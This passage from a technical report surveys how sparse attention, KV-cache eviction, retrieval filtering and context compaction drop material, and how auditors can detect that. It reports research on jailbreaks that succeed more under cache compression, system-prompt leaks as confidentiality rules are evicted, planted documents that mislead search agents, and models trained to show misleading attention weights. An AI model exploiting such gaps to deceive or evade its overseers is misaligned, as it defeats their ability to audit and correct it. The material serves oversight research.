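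Operators may be better off recomputing the selection than storing it. The text of a 128K-token context takes about half a megabyte at 4 bytes per token, roughly as much as the selection log for a single generated token. An operator could save the text and rerun the model whenever an auditor asks, but this only works if the second run makes exactly the same choices. DeepSeek wrote the low-level code for V4 so that repeated calculations match bit for bit, which removes one obstacle.

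Another obstacle is that the software serving a model can change how the model selects tokens. Park and Hwu found that, at a million tokens, scoring and ranking took 53–58% of the time two models needed to read a prompt, so there is a strong reason to take shortcuts. One shortcut, HiSA, scores whole blocks of text by their average key and lets the indexer examine only the best blocks, so the indexer can miss a single important sentence in a page of boilerplate. On GLM-5.3, with room for about 8,000 candidate tokens, HiSA recovered 83.9% of the indexer's normal selection at 16K tokens but only 41.8% at 256K. Dilbaz and colleagues' own speed-up has a layer reuse an earlier layer's selection. A useful log therefore has to record which tokens attention actually read, along with the serving software and its settings.

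### Who can see the selection

Whoever runs the model can record which tokens it selects, because the program has to compute the selection anyway. Customers of a hosted service receive only text. If the developer has published the weights, a customer with enough hardware could run the same prompt and list the selected tokens, but the list might differ from the host's if the host uses a shortcut like HiSA. Otherwise, the customer has to rely on whatever log the host provides.

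In a different approach, Ho and colleagues had the model write its selection into its response. They divided the context into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens and prompted the model to mark each stretch of its reasoning with a tag for the whole context, particular segments, or only the response so far. Software then blocked the model from reading anything outside the declared range, so the tags controlled what it could read as well as describing it. Across 15 tasks, Gemma-4-31B read 45.8% fewer cached tokens and lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

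Anyone who can read the response can read these tags, but they are coarse. Gemma generated about a quarter of its tokens with the whole context open, and for those the tags don't narrow down which text it used. Blocked text might also influence the output indirectly. The model had processed the full prompt before any blocking began, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the stored data for visible tokens carries some information about hidden ones. Similarly, a token's absence from the 2,048 that DSA selects doesn't prove that it had no effect, since later tokens may already have absorbed part of its content.

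### Why attention weights are weak evidence

A list of kept tokens also doesn't show how much each contributed. Attention weights seem to measure this, because they are the proportions in which the model mixes the tokens' value vectors. Researchers have often explained a prediction by highlighting the words with high weights.

A dispute over treating attention weights as explanations began in 2019. Jain and Wallace found very different weights that led trained models to the same predictions. Serrano and Smith set the highest weights to zero and often had to remove many before the prediction changed. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues objected that the model would never have produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, so nobody would have relied on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for conditions under which attention can still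 be a plausible explanation.

More worrying for an audit is Pruthi and colleagues' finding that developers can train a model to display misleading attention weights, so that it appears to ignore information it still uses.

In sparse attention, the weights must add up to 1 over the kept tokens, so discarding some tokens raises the weights of the others. A discarded token has no weight, so an auditor can't use the weights to judge whether the model should have kept it. The indexer's scores aren't an independent check either, because the indexer learned to predict attention weights.

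### Forcing a different selection

The alternative is to rerun the model on the same prompt with a different selection, which is called a counterfactual replay. *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports such replays on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The software divided each prompt into blocks of 128 tokens and discarded a quarter or half of the blocks. In one task, the models looked up a stored value in a long context. In the other, they decided whether scientific evidence supported a claim.

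They first recorded which blocks the selector kept, which they call its *route*. Replaying the same route never changed an answer, so the replay procedure was not itself a disturbance. They then forced the model to use a route with evidence for the right answer, and separately one with evidence for a wrong answer. For each they computed

M = log P(wrong answer) − log P(right answer)

M was clearly higher on the wrong-evidence route in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, task and discard rate, and never clearly lower. The largest difference was 2.08 *logits* (a logarithmic unit), which multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by eight. The smallest clear difference was 0.02, which changes the odds by 2%. The large effects came from the scientific claims, while the lookup differences were all 0.13 or less.

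This shows that the choice of blocks can make a different answer more likely. But the researchers picked the routes, so it doesn't measure how often the selector makes a harmful choice by itself.

In their more controlled main experiment, each prompt contained three 128-token cards. The *gold* card held the label of the correct answer among filler, the *poison* card held the label of a wrong answer in the same position, and the *benign* card was all filler. Any two cards differed by a single token. Ren and colleagues ran all six orders of the cards and averaged the results, so that a card's position couldn't explain its effect.

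They then forced four routes that were identical except for one block, which was the gold card, the poison card, the benign card or a separate filler block as a neutral control. The difference in M between the poison route and the benign route is the effect of one misleading label.

A misleading label also sways a model that reads everything, so they needed a baseline. They ran the same prompts with no blocks discarded and replaced the wrong label with filler to get the equivalent difference under full ("dense") attention. The final measure is

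Δ = effect of the label with blocks discarded − effect of the label with full attention

If Δ is positive, discarding blocks made the misleading label more influential. Ren and colleagues tested two of the models this way, with 64 questions in each setting:

| Model and task | Δ, 25% discarded | Δ, 50% discarded | Δ, 75% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, lookup | −0.31 | +0.16 | +0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, lookup | −0.73 | −0.70 | −0.60 |
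| Qwen3-8B, scientific claims | +0.19 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scientific claims | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.29 |

In the first row, changing only how much the software discarded flipped the sign of the effect. An operator who raised the discard rate to save money could therefore turn a weakened influence into a strengthened one. The values rise with the discard rate in three of the four rows. They fall for Qwen3-8B on scientific claims, although the paper says at one point that all four rows rise, and two of the three values in that row are too close to zero to be sure of their sign.

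### Why the averages hid the effect

Ren and colleagues ran three preplanned tests that pooled the results across models and tasks. None showed an effect (p = 0.995, 0.771 and 0.541). They attribute this to positive and negative effects cancelling out, and argue that average benchmark scores can miss the same kind of shift.

Cancellation may not be the whole explanation. Five of the eight values of Δ at the two lower discard rates are negative, and the average of all eight is −0.29, which isn't close to zero. A test for an increase would also give a p-value like 0.995 if the average effect were a decrease. Ren and colleagues chose the setting-by-setting analysis, which they label exploratory, after the pooled tests failed. Still, the error margins for most individual settings are narrow enough that the results are hard to explain by chance.

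They propose two opposing mechanisms. The first is that the selector concentrates on blocks that contain some signal. For Qwen3-8B on the lookup task, the selector kept the gold card 75.8% of the time, the poison card 75.9% and the benign card 47.0%. It distinguished labels from filler but did not prefer the right label to the wrong one. Filler is easy to rank below a label, so this doesn't show how well the selector would choose between two ordinary paragraphs.

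In the second mechanism, discarding blocks cuts connections through which a card affects the answer. With full attention, the misleading label shifted M by 4.48 logits for Qwen3-8B on the lookup task. With a quarter of the blocks discarded, the shift was 4.09. Isolating the card's block from all other blocks reduced the shift to zero in all 1,536 runs. This confirms that the card works through these connections, but the result was expected because an isolated block has no path to the answer. The drop from 4.48 to 4.09 better indicates how much ordinary sparse attention reduces the card's influence.

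The effects were larger when the test used real evidence instead of single labels. All eight estimates were negative, from −0.36 to −2.15, although each used only 16 questions and one was too uncertain to exclude zero. In a separate test, misleading passages succeeded less often with KV-cache eviction than with a full cache, by a little over one percentage point for Qwen2.5-7B and by 10 to 16 points for Qwen3-8B.

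The models became harder to mislead, but a selector that can't distinguish genuine passages from planted ones may also weaken a true warning. In the supplier check, most of the file supports payment and one email contradicts the rest, much as a planted passage contradicts the genuine ones around it.

These experiments used small models and 128-token blocks, so they don't establish the size or direction of the effect in DSA, which selects single tokens or groups of four. Anyone who runs a DSA model could adapt the test, because they can force and replay the positions the model selects.

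### Instructions that vanish from the cache

Eviction can remove instructions as well as evidence. Chen and colleagues tested their five policies on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as answering in a particular language. As they evicted more of the cache, the models stopped following some types of instruction much sooner than others. Performance also declined earlier on prompts with several instructions than on prompts with one. The models' output did not indicate that part of the prompt was being ignored.

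The next tests used *system prompts*, the standing instructions that a provider puts before every conversation. Providers reuse these constantly, so compressing them saves a lot of computation. Each test prompt had a confidentiality rule against revealing the model's instructions, followed by a directive about how to respond. A simulated user then asked the model to repeat all its instructions.

With little eviction, the models mostly refused to reveal the directive. As eviction increased, they kept following it but began to reveal it. At very high levels of eviction, they leaked it less because they no longer had enough of the text to repeat. A provider that tested only whether the model still did its job could miss the leaks.

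Most of the policies evicted much more of the confidentiality rule than of the directive, and StreamingLLM and SnapKV were especially uneven. StreamingLLM keeps the most recent tokens, so it evicts earlier text first. SnapKV uses the last few tokens to decide which tokens to keep, and those last few belonged to the directive. When the researchers put the directive first, the directive quickly deteriorated instead. In either order, a saved copy of the prompt would contain both instructions in full, so an overseer reading it would have no reason to think that one of them had stopped working.

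*Fair eviction*, the remedy Chen and colleagues propose, gives each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length:

b_X / n_X = b_Y / n_Y

Here n is the number of tokens in an instruction and b is the number the software keeps. If a rule has 60 tokens, a directive has 140 and the cache has room for 100, the software keeps 30 tokens from the rule and 70 from the directive, using the usual policy to pick which ones. A second remedy, *whitelisting*, protects tokens that a person has marked, in this case the words that forbid disclosure.

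To compare the remedies, they averaged the gain in following the directive and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the improvements when the software evicts 40% to 70% of the cache:

| Policy | Fair, Llama3 | Fair, Qwen2.5 | Whitelist, Llama3 | Whitelist, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.169 |
| SnapKV | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.124 |
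| TOVA | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| H2O | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| K-Norm | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

All the changes are improvements, but under fair eviction only StreamingLLM's gains are large, and four of the ten gains are smaller than their reported margins of variation. Keeping equal shares of the two instructions doesn't guarantee keeping the right tokens. K-Norm already kept nearly equal shares of both and still performed poorly, because it kept the wrong tokens from each.

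Both remedies also require knowing where each instruction begins and ends. That is feasible for a fixed system prompt but difficult when an agent's context keeps growing while the software evicts tokens. Fair eviction also assumes that the instructions are equally important. In the supplier check, the rule about phoning before changing bank details would get no more protection per word than a rule about formatting.

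An overseer's record of evictions would at least be small. If each layer of a 61-layer model makes one keep-or-drop decision per token in a 128K-token prompt, storing each decision as a single bit takes about 1 MB. With this record and the text, an auditor could calculate the share of each instruction that survived, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Eviction that takes safety into account

Models also refuse harmful requests less reliably after some kinds of eviction. Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, attacked Llama-3.1-8B with *jailbreaks*, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past the model's safeguards. They compared a full cache with FastKV, a compression method set to keep 25% of the tokens. With FastKV, the success rate rose from 44.0% to 50.6% for attacks written with the same model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% for attacks written with a different model.

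The proposed explanation is that the wrapping attracts so much attention that words from the harmful request fall below the selection cutoff. Later layers then have too little evidence of harm to trigger a refusal. If this is right, someone can write a prompt that makes the selector drop the words that matter most for safety.

AnchorKV changes how FastKV scores tokens. Ni and Lao averaged the model's keys over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then used the difference between the averages as a direction that indicates harm. This direction separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly (0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). During compression, the software measures how far each token's key points in that direction and subtracts a penalty from the token's score.

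The penalty makes harmful-looking tokens more likely to be dropped, even though Ni and Lao blame the failed refusals on losing such tokens. An earlier defense, RobustKV, similarly suppressed the harmful request so that the model had less of it to act on. Ni and Lao report that the penalty improves safety substantially and reduces usefulness slightly, but that too strong a penalty removes content the model needs and makes its behavior less safe again.

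The method also makes the tokens left in the cache a poorer record of what the user asked. A monitor that examined only those tokens could miss a harmful request because the safety mechanism had removed it.

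## Retrieval filtering in search and research agents

Sparse attention and eviction work on text that is already in the prompt. Most of what a research agent leaves out never enters the prompt, because the search tool didn't return it or the agent didn't open it. The agent may search a company's archive or a large part of the web and read only a few dozen pages.

### Where documents drop out

Before a search, software splits the documents into passages and computes an *embedding* for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The agent writes a query, and a retriever returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's, or that share the most words with it. A slower model, the *reranker*, often reorders these passages and forwards only the highest-ranked. The agent usually receives titles and short excerpts, chooses which documents to open, and decides when it has read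 enough. Relevant documents can drop out at any of these steps.

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that runs from splitting to reranking and traced its wrong answers to their causes in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. One question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The retriever gave the passage with the answer a low score because its text used "the country" instead of the name. Another question was about two companies, but all the top-ranked passages were about the same one. A third was which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The retriever found the passage with the eight-year sentence, but the reranker scored it too low to pass on, and the system answered that the other defendant's four-year sentence was longer.

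Each step has its own candidate pool. A log of the reranker's choices would include the eight-year sentence but not the typhoon passage, which the reranker never received.

### How early findings steer later choices

An agent writes its next query after reading the results of the last one, so a small difference at the start can change everything it reads afterwards. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured this with 10 models and 1,000 fictional worlds. Each world had 19 to 29 very short documents and a question with a known answer. The researchers kept the question and documents the same and varied the agent's starting point.

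In one test, the first results page listed a document supporting the wrong answer and another supporting the right one, and software swapped their order. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of the ten models gave that answer 8 to 66 percentage points more often. Missing responses made the tenth model's result unreliable. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full and no search was needed, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The limit of three tool calls in the search version may explain part of the difference.

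Another test gave agents a fabricated history of ten searches along a dead end. Qwen3-Next moved on to a productive line of search in every trial with no history, in 87% of trials after ten neutral searches of about the same length, and in only 23.5% after the ten dead-end searches. Seven other models also moved on less often after the dead-end searches than after the neutral ones, by 4 to 17 percentage points.

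The third test added a user's wrong guess to the question, followed by "I'm not sure — can you check?" The table gives the change in percentage points for four of the models:

| Model | Correct answers | Search returned counterevidence | Agent opened counterevidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

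GPT-5.6 Luna's searches mostly stopped returning the counterevidence. Qwen3-Next's searches usually still returned it, but the agent opened it less often. GLM-5 opened it about as often as before but got more answers wrong. The changes for Claude Opus 5 were all too small to distinguish from chance. The search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the user's guess would favor documents containing that name. The effect on Luna may therefore be larger than it would be with a search tool that matches meaning.

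Opening more counterevidence did not reliably make agents more accurate. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading answer, MiniMax M2.5 opened counterevidence 7 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate with almost no change in what it opened. Counting opened documents is therefore a poor way for an overseer to check whether such an instruction works.

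### Why correct citations are not enough

A report can cite every source correctly and still rest on a one-sided selection of studies. Suppose a pool contains ten studies that favor a treatment and ten that oppose it, and the agent reads only eight of the favorable ones. A citation checker would confirm that each of the eight supports the claim attached to it, but would miss the imbalance because it would never read the other 12.

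Xiao and colleagues, a separate team from Xiao and Yu, propose comparing what the agent read with the whole pool. Each document i gets a score Y_i, from −1 if it fully opposes the claim to +1 if it fully supports it. For a pool of N documents, the *candidate-pool target* is the plain average:

θ* = (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_N) / N

The *opened mean* is the same average taken over only the documents the agent read. In the treatment example, the target is 0 and the opened mean is +1.

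Their method, *Causal Evidence Selection Correction* (CESS), estimates the target from the log of a single search. For each round t, the log must contain p_t, the probability that the search would pick the document it picked given everything that had happened so far, and s_t, the probability that the search would reach round t. If c_k is the probability of stopping just before round k, then s_t = (1 − c_1) × … × (1 − c_t). CESS also needs a separate model to predict a score m_i for every document in the pool before the search begins.

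With K as the maximum number of rounds and T as the number that took place, the basic estimate is

m̄ + (1/K) × Σ_t (Y_t − m_t) / (N × p_t × s_t)

where m̄ is the average prediction over the whole pool, Y_t is the actual score of the document opened in round t, and m_t is its predicted score. The first term covers every document, including the unread ones. The sum then corrects it, using the prediction errors on the documents the agent did read. Dividing by p_t gives more weight to a document that the search was unlikely to pick, because it has to stand in for similar documents that the search usually misses. Dividing by s_t does the same for late rounds that many searches never reach.

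Statisticians call such an estimator *doubly robust*. It is exact when the predictions are perfect, because every error is zero and m̄ already equals the target. Even with poor predictions, it is right on average if the selection probabilities are correct. A document with selection probability p and prediction error e contributes e/(N × p) when the search picks it, which happens a fraction p of the time. Its average contribution is therefore e/N, so every document's error counts equally, however likely the search was to pick it.

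The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning right on average over many searches, if two conditions hold. First, the logged probabilities must be the ones the software used. Second, there must be *overlap*, which means that at every point the search can reach, each document in the pool has some chance of being selected and each round has some chance of taking place.

### Four documents, one opened

In this example, a pool has four documents with scores +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the target is 0. The agent opens one document, picking each supporting document with probability 0.45 and each opposing one with probability 0.05. All the predictions are 0 to keep the arithmetic simple, which leaves only the weighting by probability.

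| The agent opens | Probability | Opened mean | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supporting document | 0.90 | +1 | 1 / (4 × 0.45) = +0.56 |
| An opposing document | 0.10 | −1 | −1 / (4 × 0.05) = −5 |
| Average over many searches | | +0.8 | 0 |

The weighting removes the bias, but no single search gives the right answer. The estimate is +0.56 nine times out of ten and −5 the tenth time, which is impossible for an average of scores between −1 and +1. The standard deviation is 1.67. Replacing −5 with −1, the lowest possible value, would keep every estimate within the possible range, but it would bias the estimates again by raising their average to 0.4.

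Good predictions help more. If the model predicts +0.8 for the supporting documents and −0.8 for the opposing ones, the two possible estimates become +0.11 and −1. They still average 0, and the standard deviation falls to 0.33.

CESS also *shrinks* the estimate, moving it part of the way back toward the average prediction:

CESS = m̄ + λ × (basic estimate − m̄)

CESS then limits the result to the range from −1 to +1. With λ = 0, it uses only the predictions, and with λ = 1 it applies the full correction. Values in between reduce variation but introduce some bias. Xiao and colleagues chose λ using separate questions before the test.

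Now suppose the agent can never open the opposing documents. No weighting can recover their scores, because there is never an observation to weight. If ρ is the share of the pool that the search cannot reach and θ₊ is the average score of the rest, the target can lie anywhere between

(1 − ρ) × θ₊ − ρ and (1 − ρ) × θ₊ + ρ

Here ρ is 0.5 and θ₊ is 1, so the interval is [0, 1]. The evidence may be anywhere from evenly balanced to entirely supportive, and the search log cannot narrow the interval further.

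An ordinary search filter creates this problem on a much larger scale. A deterministic *top-k* filter always returns the k highest-scoring documents, so every other document has a selection probability of zero. If it returned 12 of the supplier's 200 documents and all 12 supported payment, ρ would be 0.94 and the interval would run from −0.88 to +1. Xiao and colleagues simulated deterministic selection with an average of 3.6% of the pool reachable. Their interval contained the true target in all 16,000 cases, but at that level of access it covers about 96% of the possible range.

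Even with a complete log, the operator has to design the search so that it sometimes picks low-ranked documents, and record the chance of each pick. The agent will then use some of its budget on documents that look useless. Alternatively, an overseer can leave the filter as it is and read a random sample of the documents it discarded.

### Tests on medical studies and a public agent

The main test used MS2, a collection of medical studies grouped by review question. Two open models searched for evidence on 200 questions, which had 3,169 candidate studies in total. Each model searched each question three times: with the studies in their original order, with supporting studies first, and with opposing studies first. This made 1,200 searches of four rounds each.

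They then connected CESS to Open Deep Research, a publicly available research agent, and ran it on 36 debatable claims with documents labeled for or against. They ran each claim with two document orders and three random seeds, for a total of 216 searches. The main analysis used the first two documents from each search. In the table, "error" is the average distance from the target, and "shift" is how far the estimate moved when the order changed from supporting-first to opposing-first.

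| Estimate | MS2 error | MS2 shift | Public agent error | Public agent shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened mean | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Doubly robust, without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On MS2, CESS cut the error by 9.2% and the shift by 39.4% compared with the opened mean. On the public agent, it cut them by 60.1% and 87.2%. The unshrunk estimator did worse on MS2 than no correction. It is right on average, but that helps little when each search opens only four documents.

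On the public agent, the predictions account for nearly all of the reduction in error. Using them alone, without any information from the search, reduced the error from 0.573 to 0.240. Shrinking toward a fixed prediction also makes any method look stable, so Xiao and colleagues compared CESS with a simpler shrinkage method in 28 settings. At equal error, CESS had a clearly smaller shift in 10 settings and a larger shift in none. At equal shift, however, it had clearly lower error in only 3 settings and higher error in 10.

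The researchers also replaced the agent's normal search tool with a fixed set of documents and a weighted lottery that gave every document at least about a 1% chance of being picked. This was necessary to create overlap, and an operator would have to make a similar change before using CESS on a live system.

CESS also measures only the average direction of the evidence. Suppose the fraud warning in the supplier's file scores −1 and the other 199 documents are neutral. The target is then −0.005, almost the same as the 0 it would be without the warning. The method is better suited to questions where many documents each carry a little weight, such as whether a drug works, than to questions that one document can settle.

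### Correcting the estimate hides the effect of the search

An overseer may also want to know how much a particular ranking skewed the agent's reading, which corrected estimates can't show.

In the four-document example, suppose a second ranking reverses the odds, so that each opposing document has a 0.45 probability of being opened and each supporting one 0.05. The opened mean then averages −0.8 instead of +0.8, so changing the ranking shifts what the agent reads by 1.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. But the weighted estimate averages 0 under both rankings, so comparing the weighted estimates would suggest that the ranking had no effect.

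The theorem that Xiao and colleagues prove covers any two search policies g and g′ that satisfy the overlap condition. If an estimator is right on average under both, then

E[estimate under g] − E[estimate under g′] = θ* − θ* = 0

whatever the policies did to the agent's reading.

The researchers measured the effects of document choice and stopping directly on 200 MS2 questions with two models. They compared the agent's own choice of documents with a uniformly random choice, and its own stopping decisions with a fixed ten rounds. They ran every combination three times, for 4,800 searches in total. The measured effect of document choice was fairly repeatable, scoring about 0.68 out of 1. Ranking the questions by the differences between CESS estimates gave a quite different order from the direct measurements, with rank correlations of only 0.24 and 0.27. The effect of stopping scored only 0.10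 for repeatability, so three runs are too few to say how an agent's decision to stop affected its reading on any one question.

### Probing a live pipeline for missed documents

CESS requires a defined pool and a logged probability for everything in it. Companies with 100 million passages that change daily usually have neither. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for collections like these, developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The audit runs further queries through the existing search tool and checks whether the results contain anything new.

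The audit begins with the pipeline's normal answer and the documents behind it. A language model lists the topics those documents cover, along with the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer. It then writes five questions about relevant topics missing from the list, each of which must include one of those names, numbers or dates. The pipeline's retriever returns up to 50 documents per question. Another model labels each document as a new topic, a new subtopic, redundant, irrelevant or contradictory. New topics and subtopics are added to a list of gaps, and the process repeats for up to three rounds.

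Joshi and colleagues checked the probing on public test collections, where the relevant documents are already known. For questions that require chaining several facts, it recovered 90.1% of the relevant documents from an average of 238 candidates per question. The top 500 results from the same kind of search contained 77.2%. Asking a different question helps more than going deeper into one ranked list, because each question produces a different ranking.

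On a collection of COVID-19 research with about 493 relevant documents per question, the probing found slightly fewer relevant documents than the top 500 results of a keyword search (22.1% against 24.1%). But 21.2% of what it found did not appear in the top 500 results of any of the three search methods tested. Three annotators judged 123 such documents from two of the collections, and a majority agreed for 78.9% of them that the document added information missing from the original answer.

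The researchers also audited 200 real queries on each of two live systems, with about 123 million and 70 million passages. Follow-up probing supplied 77% and 78% of the topics found. Nearly every query had at least one gap, so the presence of a gap can't separate good searches from bad ones, and the list of missed topics is more useful than the count. Annotators checked 180 of the documents the judge had counted as filling gaps and agreed that 73.9% added something. The paper also reports an average "gap rate" of 0.991 for one system, defined as the share of topics that are gaps, which is hard to reconcile with the 77%.

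### What the judge can miss

The judge's own errors are harder to detect, because the annotators who checked the live systems saw only documents that the judge had accepted. On the public collections with few relevant documents per question, the audit missed 64 relevant documents. The judge wrongly rejected 3 of them, and the probing questions did not retrieve the other 61. In one case, the original answer had named the wrong actor, and every follow-up question was then about that actor.

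On the COVID-19 collection, the judge tended to merge distinct findings into one broad topic. It labeled a paper on laboratory results in different age groups as redundant, although all three annotators said the paper added information on children. The topic rules can have a similar effect by design, because the audit counts a topic as covered even if a search finds only some examples of it. In the supplier's file, an old email about a different scam could make "fraud warnings" count as covered even if the search missed the relevant warning.

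The judge also discards every document it labels "contradictory", along with the irrelevant ones. If it gives that label to documents that contradict the original answer, the audit will drop the counterevidence an overseer most needs. An operator could avoid this by keeping contradictory documents in a separate list for a person to read.

Each audited query takes 250 to 500 model calls, and the median cost was $1.68 on one live system and $1.79 on the other. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a sample of queries periodically, for example before a change to the search index. They also recommend occasionally checking the judge against documents people have labeled.

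### When the agent has already found the counterevidence

An agent may find the right documents but not use them. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this with 100 research tasks whose correct answers aren't stated in any single document. In each task, two separate chains of records, such as shipping logs and certificates, both lead to the correct answer. The researchers ran each task once with these records available and again after adding one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a false answer.

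| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

Depending on the model, agents gave the planted answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had answered correctly without it. Newer models may do better.

In all 100 runs with the false document, GPT-5.4's searches also returned at least one true record. But it searched 4.5 times on average, compared with 7.1 without the false document, and the share of runs in which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. In many cases it seems to have accepted the direct answer and stopped searching.

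Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. One task asked which supplier had a current safety certificate and had delivered all three of its April shipments on time. By the seventh search, the agent had retrieved records showing that Palisade Coatings met both conditions and that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the record of the late delivery again, but the agent still answered Rook Machining, the answer given in the false document. The researchers picked this case by hand to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

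When the prompt supplied all the records directly, GPT-5.4 answered every task correctly without the false document and 91 of 100 with it. That fits Xiao and Yu's finding that the order of results mattered much less once agents had all the evidence. Instructions also helped. In a run that started at 12 correct answers, a general reminder to verify the answer raised the total to 28. Two instructions that specifically warned against relying on summaries that state an answer directly raised it to 67 and 64. Those two instructions describe the trap in advance, which a real operator could rarely do.

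As in the Rook Machining case, a log of retrieved documents can look complete to an auditor even when the agent has disregarded the decisive one. Similar problems arise when an agent has to choose between conflicting tool results. To detect this, the overseer would have to compare the answer with the retrieved records, or replay the last step without the false document to see whether the answer changes.

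### Recording why a memory was excluded

Agents that keep notes between sessions also search their own memory. *MemAudit* (2026) compared the full contents of such a memory with what normal retrieval returned, and found that the memory often held evidence that retrieval could not find. Some exclusions are deliberate, and an auditor needs to distinguish them from accidental ones.

*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats relevance and permission to use a memory as separate questions. A memory is *admissible* if it belongs to the right person or project, no policy forbids its use, and it is still valid for the question. Each of these three checks returns yes, no or unresolved. A "no" on any check excludes the memory and supplies the reason, while three "yes" results admit it. Any other combination leaves its status unresolved.

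Whether to exclude a memory depends on the question as well as on the memory. If a user changes a flight from March 7 to March 14, the old date should not be used in an out-of-office reply. But if the user asks how a medicine's dosing times changed, the old times are part of the answer. Permanently marking a memory "outdated" would therefore exclude it from some answers that should include it.

Keeping "unresolved" as a separate status also prevents a system from appearing safer just because nobody labeled its data. If an agent retrieves 20 memories, of which three clearly break a rule and two are unresolved, the share of violations is between 15% and 25%. Wang and colleagues also follow each memory's ID from storage to retrieval to the prompt, then check whether its content appears in the answer. This distinguishes memories that the search missed from those that a rule removed.

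These reasons have to come from labels that the system stores with each memory. In one test, two language models tried to identify inadmissible memories from the text alone. The researchers let them wrongly exclude at most 1% of the memories a question required. GPT-5.6 Sol caught no violations within that limit, and Gemini 3.6 Flash could not meet it at any setting.

People also find some of the labels hard to apply. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on whom a memory belonged to (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), moderately on whether it was current (0.67), and barely more than chance would predict on whether a policy prohibited its use (0.08). A log entry that gives "policy" as the reason for an exclusion may therefore need rechecking.

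*TRACE* (2026) proposes recording reasons earlier, when a memory is first stored. A gate accepts each record, accepts it with a qualification, quarantines it or rejects it, then saves the decision with a list of the checks that failed. Quarantined records stay searchable but are marked, so a later reader can tell an unproven claim from a missing one. The record also lists the evidence that would settle the claim, and the gate checks the record again if that evidence arrives.

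Reasons like these fit exclusions that follow a rule, but most documents that a search leaves out simply rank too low. The only reason a log could record for the missing fraud warning might therefore be its rank, and even that is often unavailable afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-term agent memory, found little work on auditing how agents use what they store. If a system didn't record at the time where its memories came from, auditors can inspect what it holds now but can't reconstruct which memories led to a past action.

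## Context pruning and compaction in long-running agents

Agents also lose material they have already read. Over hours of work, tool results, messages and the model's own reasoning can outgrow the context window, so the harness removes or rewrites older parts of the history. Unlike KV-cache eviction, this changes the text itself.

### Clearing old tool results

The simplest method deletes old tool results by a fixed rule. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes one that starts, by default, when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. It replaces old results with placeholders, oldest first, and keeps the three most recent. The model's own tool requests normally stay in the prompt, so a model that opened a contract still has a record of doing so and can open it again. Developers can exempt a tool, such as a bank account check, from clearing.

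*Observation masking* works similarly but replaces every tool result older than a set number of turns. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 comparison on software tasks in which agents using masking solved as many tasks as agents that summarized the history, and cost less. They also cite an internal Anthropic test in which clearing tool results improved performance on search tasks by 29%. A page of search results is often no longer useful once the model has picked a link from it.

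Clearing leaves the user's messages alone, so an instruction such as "ask me before paying" survives, but a rule that the agent read in a document may be lost. In the supplier check, the clause requiring a phone call was in the contract, which the agent received as a tool result.

FocusAgent trims web pages before the main agent reads them, so the main agent cannot use the deleted lines or copy an important one into its notes. Clearing removes text only after the agent has read it, so the agent can do both on first reading, though the contract clause would not yet have looked important.

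### Summarizing the history

Most agent software relies mainly on summaries. It usually requests one when the history fills 90–95% of the window, according to Salle and colleagues. In Anthropic's software kit for developers, the steps are:

1. After each response, the software adds up the tokens used and compares the total with a limit, 100,000 by default.
2. Above the limit, it adds a message asking the model to summarize its work so far.
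3. The model writes the summary.
4. The software deletes the whole message history and puts the summary in its place.
5. The agent continues from the summary.

In Anthropic's example, compaction shrinks a history approaching 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. It removes the user's first message along with the rest of the history, even though people tend to put their instructions there. The system prompt usually stays because harnesses store it separately from the conversation.

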